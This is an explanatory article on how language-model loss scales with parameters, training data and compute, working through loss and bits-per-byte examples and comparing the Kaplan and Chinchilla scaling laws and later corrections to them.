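# How language models improve with size and data, and whether a network ten times larger than GPT-3 would reach human level

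## What do "larger" and "better" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and the other well-known chatbots all began as predictors of this kind. The predictions improve in a surprisingly regular way as the program gets larger and trains on more text. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had about ten times as many adjustable numbers as any earlier model of its type. Its results prompted speculation that a network ten times larger still might match people on many tasks.

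The speculation that a network ten times larger than GPT-3 would reach human level is hard to judge as it stands. "Ten times larger" has several meanings, which differ in cost by a factor of ten. A model can also get better at predicting text without getting better at a particular job.

### Tokens, parameters and the base model

A language model reads and predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, and rare words are split into several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 96 gigabytes of web text contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.2 bytes per token (a byte stores one plain English character).

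A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers through successive layers to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The multipliers are the model's parameters, and training sets their values. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, N. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and the name GPT-3 normally refers to the largest. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is the length of the list for each token. Those two figures nearly determine its size. Kaplan and colleagues approximate N as 12 × layers × width², which gives 174 billion for GPT-3.

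GPT-3 is a dense network, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, so their size can be measured by either total or active parameters. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 80 billion active ones, according to *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. It is sixteen times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters but less than half the size by active parameters.

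Parameters start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a passage of text. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

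Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training uses examples or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model follow instructions and work through problems. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training gives access to it. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 as a base model. They got it to do tasks by writing an instruction into the prompt, often along with 10 to 100 worked examples, a method called few-shot testing.

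### Loss, worked out on one sentence

The standard measure of how well a base model predicts is its cross-entropy loss, or just loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To use the same sentence with made-up probabilities, suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.40 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like".

The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.91. They add up to 7.13, and their average, 2.38, is the loss. A model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a right token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and left the rest unchanged, the loss would drop to 2.15.

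Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 10.8. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10.8 equally likely tokens. Several recent publications use the term log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

Bits per byte expresses the same thing per unit of text instead of per token. Dividing 7.13 by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to 10.3 bits. The three tokens, with the space before each, take up 22 bytes, so the model scores 0.47 bits per byte. In general,

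bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token).

Predictions can be measured in bits because predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token of probability p, so anyone with the model could store those 22 bytes in roughly 10 bits, instead of the 176 that plain storage takes. This is why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls a pretrained model a compressor in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article in which the company published losses for its own models.

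A real measurement averages over far more than three tokens. It uses held-out text, which the model did not train on, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

### Why two losses may not be comparable

Suppose a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a second model gives these pieces probabilities of 0.025 and 0.8. Their product is 0.02, the same probability the first model gave the whole word, so the two models predict the sentence equally well. But the same total of 7.13 is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss falls from 2.38 to 1.78 and the perplexity from 10.8 to 5.9. Bits per byte stays at 0.47 because the number of bytes has not changed.

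In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi passes on a worry that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary normally packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict and raises the loss per token. An uncorrected switch to a larger vocabulary would therefore make the later models look worse than they are.

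Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but the score still depends on which text the model is predicting. Computer code, with its closing brackets and repeated names, is much easier to predict than a novel. OpenAI measured its models on its own codebase, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of only 2.7. We can't tell from that figure how well GPT-3.5 would predict newspapers. The training text matters too. Pachocki notes that, because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

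Comparisons work when these things stay the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, can discuss a trend across 13 OpenAI models because OpenAI scored them all on one fixed held-out dataset. Microsoft could make a comparison across companies because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and the two companies share a tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, gave a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a Microsoft base model on that test set. He called the access a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider use.

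Changing the test text distorts comparisons between models less when they were all trained on the same material. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as web text, and found that the losses differed by a roughly constant amount, so the improvement with size looked much the same.

### Training compute

Training a larger network takes more arithmetic, and so does training on more text. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It can be estimated closely from N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens.

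When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N operations. To find out how to adjust the parameters, the training procedure then works backward through the network, at about twice the cost, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole of training

C ≈ 6ND.

The formula leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another. That work makes up under 2% of the forward pass for a network as wide as GPT-3 with a 2,048-token input limit, according to Kaplan and colleagues' operation count.

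GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or somewhat over a terabyte of text at 4.2 bytes per token. With N at 174 billion, its training took about 6 × 174 billion × 300 billion = 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to do this. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in this formula is the number of active parameters, which is why MAI-Base-2 needs less arithmetic per token than GPT-3 despite having sixteen times as many parameters in total.

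### Power laws and the floor under them

Scaling laws are formulas that predict loss from N, D or C. They are based on the power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.8.

| Parameters | Loss | Fall in loss | Log₁₀ of parameters | Log₁₀ of loss | Fall in log₁₀ of loss |
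|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.00 | | 6 | 0.699 | |
| 10 million | 4.00 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.602 | 0.097 |
| 100 million | 3.20 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.505 | 0.097 |
| 1 billion | 2.56 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.408 | 0.097 |
| 10 billion | 2.05 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.311 | 0.097 |
| 100 billion | 1.64 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.214 | 0.097 |

On ordinary axes, this curve falls steeply and then looks almost flat. The first 9 million extra parameters take 1.00 off the loss, and the last 90 billion take off 0.41. On logarithmic axes, the same numbers make a straight line, because each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same percentage. The law can therefore still hold when a chart on ordinary axes seems to level off. Even when the line is straight on logarithmic axes, large improvements can take far more parameters. Halving the loss here takes about 1,300 times as many. The slope Kaplan and colleagues measured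 in their experiments was gentler still, with each doubling of N multiplying the loss by about 0.95.

Under a pure power law, the loss would approach zero as the network grew without limit. This cannot happen with real text, because some of it is unpredictable. If a file records tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69, however large it is. Ordinary writing is also partly unpredictable. For example, the earlier text of a letter does not determine which name the writer will mention next. The part of the loss that no predictor could remove is called the irreducible loss.

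With a floor of this sort, the line gradually flattens. If 1.00 of the 5.00 in the first row is irreducible, only the other 4.00 shrinks by a fifth at each step. The loss at 100 billion parameters is then 2.31, and its logarithm falls by 0.076 at the first step but only 0.058 at the last. Kaplan and colleagues saw no such flattening in their data, though they accepted that it had to come eventually.

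Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the perplexity floor for OpenAI's code. He expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will accompany larger increases in intelligence. He may be right, but this is hard to test while the floor is unknown.

### Three readings of "ten times larger"

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest dense model before it, which had 17 billion. The speculation was about another tenfold increase. In parameters alone, that would mean a network of 1.75 trillion, but parameters are only one of the quantities that could grow.

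| Reading | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Ten times the parameters, same amount of text | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly | 550 billion | 950 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten times the parameters, with text to match | 1.75 trillion | 3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

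The even split is just one way to use ten times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' rule would have put most of the increase into parameters, giving a network of about 940 billion parameters trained on only 560 billion tokens. The meaning of "text to match" is also debatable. The table increases text in proportion to parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a network eight times larger needed only about five times as much text. The disagreement makes a significant difference to the price of training, because increasing both parameters and text tenfold takes a hundred times as much arithmetic as GPT-3 did.

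### Three questions about "better"

Scaling raises three separate questions: whether loss keeps falling as networks grow, whether lower loss raises scores on tasks, and whether high scores amount to human-level ability. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next, though people who talk about scaling often assume it does.

Loss is a property of the base model. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Task scores are affected by that training and by much else. OpenAI acknowledges in its article that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers drastically raises its abilities without changing its perplexity.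 The prompt can also change a score. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. The model's parameters, and therefore its loss on any given held-out text, were the same each time.

A claim that a model has human-level ability can be checked only if it names a task and a group of people. GPT-3 could write short news articles that human evaluators had difficulty telling from articles by people, but it struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also warned that, for the specially trained models of the time, a benchmark score nominally at human level may exaggerate how well a model does the underlying task. If a model equals the average adult on a reading test, that result doesn't show how well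 it would do the reading a paralegal does.

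## How does loss fall as parameters and training data grow?

Researchers had seen power laws in neural networks well before GPT-3. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found that training data should grow faster than the network. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded the opposite for language models, that data could grow more slowly than the network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues then argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the two should grow at the same rate, and their answer has held up best.

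Everyone in this dispute agrees that loss falls predictably, but they disagree about how to divide a budget between parameters and text. The answer largely determines how a network ten times the size of GPT-3 should be built and what it would cost.

### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the same type of network as GPT-3 and almost every later language model. The networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

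Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of N, their parameter count. The embedding is a table that holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600, it has 80 million entries. They excluded it because the losses of networks with different numbers of layers then fell on a single line. This choice caused a good part of the later confusion.

The shape of the network mattered very little. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with about the same number of parameters but 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This makes it reasonable to describe a transformer's size by its parameter count alone.

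Kaplan and colleagues then fitted a separate law for each factor that could limit a model's performance. To isolate the effect of the amount of training text, for example, they trained a 36-layer network on portions of their dataset of different sizes and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

| What holds the model back | Loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
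| Parameters (plenty of text, full training) | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | Loss falls by 16% |
| Training tokens (large network) | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | Loss falls by 20% |
| Training compute in FLOP (best-sized network) | (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | Loss falls by 11% |

The exponents set how steeply the loss falls. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

Each of these laws assumes that nothing else is in short supply. For the usual case, where both parameters and text are limited, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a joint formula:

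L(N, D) = [ (N_c ÷ N)^(α_N ÷ α_D) + D_c ÷ D ]^α_D

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted all four constants together and got α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, which differ slightly from the values in the table. With unlimited text, the D_c ÷ D term vanishes and only the law for parameters remains, while an infinitely large network leaves only the law for text.

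According to the formula, adding parameters helps much less when training text is scarce. With 22 billion tokens, going from 100 million parameters to 1 billion lowers the predicted loss from 2.77 to 2.37. With 220 million tokens, the same increase lowers it only from 3.28 to 3.22. The larger network has too little text to learn from and begins to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to other text.

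Kaplan and colleagues used this formula to derive their rule that a network eight times larger needs about five times as much text. The rule describes how much text a network needs to avoid overfitting when there is no limit on training time. They gave a different answer for how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute.

### Spending compute on size

During training, loss falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Larger networks also learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a very large network and stop early, while its loss is still about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. Compared with the more usual practice of training to within about 2% of that level, stopping early reached the same final loss with 65% less compute, using a network 2.7 times larger.

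To find the best size, they looked at which network had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew in proportion to C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the training tokens. (The exponents have to add up to 1, because C is roughly 6 × N × D.)

Even the modest increase in text would hardly lengthen training. A network adjusts its parameters after each batch of tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues expected most of the extra text to go into larger batches, so the number of adjustments would barely increase. They summed up their advice by writing that "big models may be more important than big data."

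Under this rule, a network eight times larger is trained on only about 2.2 times as much text, but avoiding overfitting takes a fivefold increase. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that the two rules must contradict each other at some larger scale, and they expected their laws to break down before then.

Developers followed the advice, and in two years model size tripled while the amount of training text stayed about the same. GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, which is about the same size, and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion.

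### Three estimates from DeepMind

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's team estimated the best split between parameters and text in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first describes an experiment in which networks of fixed sizes were trained for four different lengths of time, the longest being 16 times the shortest. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, it identifies the run with the lowest loss. The best network size and the best number of training tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is the compute used for training.

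"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports results for networks of many sizes trained at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The larger the network, the less text it could be trained on within a budget. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller networks lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

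Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, A ÷ N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss. The exponents α and β look so much larger than theirs mainly because α and β describe only the part of the loss that can still shrink.

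This formula shows why Hoffmann and colleagues thought Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Gopher's predicted loss is 1.97, of which 0.05 comes from its limited size and 0.22 from its limited text, so adding parameters could lower the loss by at most 0.05. A network a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, has a predicted loss of 1.92, with 0.09 from size and 0.14 from text.

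The same reasoning gives the best split in general. Suppose a developer makes a network 1% larger and cuts the text by 1% to keep the compute the same. The size term shrinks by α percent of itself, and the text term grows by β percent of itself. The best split is the point where these changes cancel:

α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

Combined with C = 6ND, this means the best N grows as C^(β ÷ (α + β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and text grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values gave an exponent of 0.46, so text grows slightly faster than parameters.

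### The test of Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared their scaling law directly with Kaplan and colleagues' law in a small test at 10²¹ FLOP. For that budget, Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's gives about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one network close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

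They estimated that the best model size for the compute used to train Gopher was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, which they named Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Bits per byte on computer code from GitHub | 0.377 | 0.337 |
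| Bits per byte on Project Gutenberg books | 0.656 | 0.548 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes the code and books in this table. It also did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks. It uses less compute per token because it has only a quarter as many parameters.

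Some of this improvement came from changes other than the new split. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored the parameters at higher precision, and slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of text. When they tested the new optimizer and higher precision on a network of 680 million parameters, the loss clearly fell with no change in size or text. They also warned that Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training text was more likely to include some of the test passages. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench for that reason.

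They compared only this one pair of models at full scale. But the result was in the direction that all three estimates predicted, and opposite to what Kaplan and colleagues' law predicted.

### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of how much data to train on did not quite agree. For a network with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the recommended amounts in their tables are 3.7 trillion tokens based on training runs of different lengths, 4.3 trillion based on fixed compute budgets, and 12 trillion based on the formula. The last figure is about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20.

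Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tracked down the cause. They worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and did not have DeepMind's data. However, the original paper included a chart with one dot per training run, where the position of the dot gave the size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They read the positions and colours out of the image file, recovered 240 runs and fitted the formula again:

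L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

They found two mistakes in the original fit. One was rounding β to 0.28, while comments in the paper's source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this small difference changes the text term by about 13%.

The other mistake was more serious. The fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped searching before it found the best constants. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

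The early stop also explains why the original paper reports such a narrow range for the exponent for the best size, which had made Besiroglu and colleagues suspicious. The paper puts the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, which would have taken around 600,000 training runs to justify, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

With the corrected constants, the exponent for the best model size is 0.51, give or take about 0.02, and the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, so the formula now agrees with the other two estimates. For Chinchilla, it predicts an excess loss over the floor of 0.08 from limited size and 0.08 from limited training text, which is almost exactly the balance that the best split requires. Gopher's excess is still unbalanced, with 0.05 from size and 0.13 from text.

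Some of the corrected constants are rather uncertain. The standard error on the 2,085 is about 1,300, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the colours only to within about 0.01. They also left out five runs with very little text per parameter, which had much higher losses than the formula can account for. Refitting the same formula to much the same data changed E, the irreducible loss, from 1.69 to 1.82, so estimates of it are evidently sensitive to how the fitting is done.

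### Ten times the compute, divided both ways

Suppose a developer has trained a network of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now gets ten times as much compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the developer would multiply the parameters by 10^0.73, or 5.4, and the text by 10^0.27, or 1.9. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the developer would multiply both by the square root of 10, or 3.2. The table also shows two further tenfold increases in compute.

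| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| 10 times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 billion | 37 billion | 7 |
| 10 times the compute, Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 20 |
| 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 |
| 1,000 times the compute, Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 billion | 630 billion | 20 |

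The difference is modest after one step, but after three, one developer's network is nearly five times the size of the other's and is trained on a fifth as much text. GPT-3, with fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, looks much more like the larger network.

In the corrected formula, after a single tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' split gives a loss only 0.01 higher than the even split does, and about 12% more compute would make up the difference. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves estimated that a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

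The errors build up, though. After the thousandfold increase, the predicted loss is 2.06 for the uneven split and 2.03 for the even split. Loss falls so slowly with compute that the even split could have reached 2.06 with less than half as much.

A network ten times larger than GPT-3 would have 1.75 trillion parameters. If its training text also grew tenfold, it would keep GPT-3's ratio of fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 35 trillion tokens and about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, roughly 1,200 times what GPT-3 used.

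*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the figure of 20 gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller network on far more text than this figure implies, because each answer then costs less to produce.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Both groups trained transformers on mostly English web text and measured loss the same way, so it's surprising that their exponents differed so much. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, caused the difference. The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a warm-up at the start of training, then falls during a long decay.

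For nearly all their runs, Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, with a decay over about 130 billion tokens. To see how a network would do with less training, they looked at its loss partway through. The learning rate was still high then, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned for that length. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had biased the results towards larger networks, but two later studies found that it explains little of the difference between the two groups' results.

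Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to Kaplan et al. leaving embedding parameters out of their count. The embedding has vocabulary × width parameters, and the rest of the network has about 12 × layers × width². If the number of layers grows in proportion to width, the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width, so the embedding grows only as the cube root of the rest.

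The embedding holds most of the parameters in a very small network but a negligible share in a network like GPT-3. According to the relation that Pearce and Song fitted to DeepMind's models, a network with 1 million other parameters has nearly 5 million in its embedding. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each, and with 1 billion other parameters, the embedding is about 5% of the total.

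Among the smallest networks, the part that Kaplan and colleagues counted has to grow a thousandfold for the total to grow tenfold, so the loss seems to depend on that part with only a third of the true exponent. Replacing α with α ÷ 3 in β ÷ (α + β) raises the exponent for the best size from about a half to about three quarters.

Pearce and Song checked this by simulation. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 networks across the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and counted parameters as that study did. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. Pearce and Song also trained five small networks with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for these was 0.49 when they counted the embedding parameters and 0.74 when they didn't. Planning a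 separate schedule for each length of training raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, ran the more thorough experiment, with over 900 training runs on two collections of web text and networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated the 2020 method and got a similar exponent for the best network size. Then they changed parts of the method one after another and measured the exponent again after each change.

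| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer's arithmetic | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also fit the decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embedding, it takes up a much larger share of a small network than of a large one. Leaving it out when counting computation understates the total by about 10% for the larger networks in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest.

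Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every network, which was too long for some of the small ones. Those networks should have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they seemed to need more text than they did. This overestimate at small sizes made the text requirement appear to grow slowly as compute increased, so it seemed best to use most of the compute budget on larger networks. Porian and colleagues instead gave each network a warm-up of as many tokens as it had parameters.

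The last correction mainly concerns batch size. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens. With batches that large, a small network on a small budget gets only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each network size. The best ratio then stayed between 11 and 22 tokens per parameter on one text collection and between 14 and 16 on the other.

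Fitting the decay to each run made little difference to the exponent, and so to the best split between parameters and data. The result in the final row matches Hoffmann and colleagues' without any decay. Decay is still worth using because it lowered the loss considerably.

Pearce and Song think the counting error accounts for most of the disagreement, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments, correcting for the last layer closes slightly less than half of the gap. The two studies were explaining different numbers, however. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for their batch size. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, and Pearce and Song from 0.73. Both studies trace the disagreement to quirks that affect small networks most, which is good reason to trust Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent over the earlier one.

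### Do the exponents depend on the data or the method?

The even split has held up across several kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on C4, another collection of web text, and found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50. On computer code from GitHub, the exponent was 0.53, a smaller change than one might expect given how much easier code is to predict.

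The best ratio of tokens to parameters seems less stable. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, also found that parameters and text should grow roughly in proportion, but that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. If that is right, the figure of 20 tokens per parameter partly reflects the quality of web text in 2022, and a developer with better text could train a larger network with the same compute.

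A near-even split is also weak evidence about how fast loss falls with scale, because the exponent for the best size depends only on the ratio of α to β. If some change in the data or the network halved them both, loss would fall much more slowly, but the best split would stay the same.

The measured steepness of the curve depends on how well researchers train their small models. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the batch size and learning rate, loss fell significantly in their small runs but hardly changed in their larger ones. Fitting a line through badly tuned small models and well-tuned large ones therefore overstates the benefit of scale.

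*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys studies of scaling laws and finds that researchers choose different equations, train their models differently and use different procedures to fit the constants. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, and published studies disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters, among other things. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas) says that people use scaling laws widely but have done little work on how best to estimate them. It collects losses and test results for 485 published models and uses them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws.

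The network's design also matters, though the details within one design may not. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later ones, where a good prediction depends on more of the earlier text.

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Liu, a researcher at MIT, proposes one in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. Liu argues that a language model has to represent many more features of text than its width has room for, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The loss from this interference shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ width. In Liu's account, the layers mostly reduce error by averaging, so another part of the loss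 shrinks as the number of layers grows. Liu also proposes a one-third power law for the length of training.

These proposals fit the Chinchilla formula rather well. If layers and width grow together, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1 ÷ width is proportional to 1 ÷ N^0.33, close to the measured exponent of 0.34 or 0.35. The proposed exponent for training text, also one third, lies between the published 0.28 and the corrected 0.37. Equal exponents would also explain the even split between parameters and text. If these proposals are right, the exponents come mainly from how transformers work and learn, which would help to explain why they change so little between web text and code. But Liu's theory came after the measurements it explains, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

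## Why might the loss curve bend?

A pure power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so people often look for a bend in that line to check whether scaling still works. A bend can have different causes. Irreducible loss makes the line flatten gradually, even when training goes perfectly. If a developer adds parameters much faster than text, the line bends sharply and continues at a shallower slope. The slope can also change, in either direction, because networks beyond some scale begin to learn something that smaller ones could not, or because what remains to be learned is harder.

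### The floor bends the line by itself

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives realistic numbers for the gradual kind of bend. With unlimited training text, the loss is the floor of 1.82 plus an excess loss of 482 ÷ N^0.348.

| Parameters | Excess loss | Loss | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 3.59 | |
| 100 million | 0.79 | 2.61 | 27% |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.18 | 17% |
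| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.89 | 4% |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 1.85 | 2% |

Every tenfold increase in parameters in the table removes 55% of the excess loss, so the excess loss alone would plot as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss also includes the constant 1.82, so its curve flattens toward the horizontal even though nothing went wrong with the training in the last row.

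The slope at any point equals the true exponent, 0.348, multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. That share is 49% at 10 million parameters, which gives a slope of 0.17, and under 2% at a trillion, which gives a slope of 0.006. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls the floor a pedestal and the shrinking slope a running exponent. Fitting a straight line to such a curve gives the average slope over the model sizes trained. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the average slope in the table is 0.079, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on different text.

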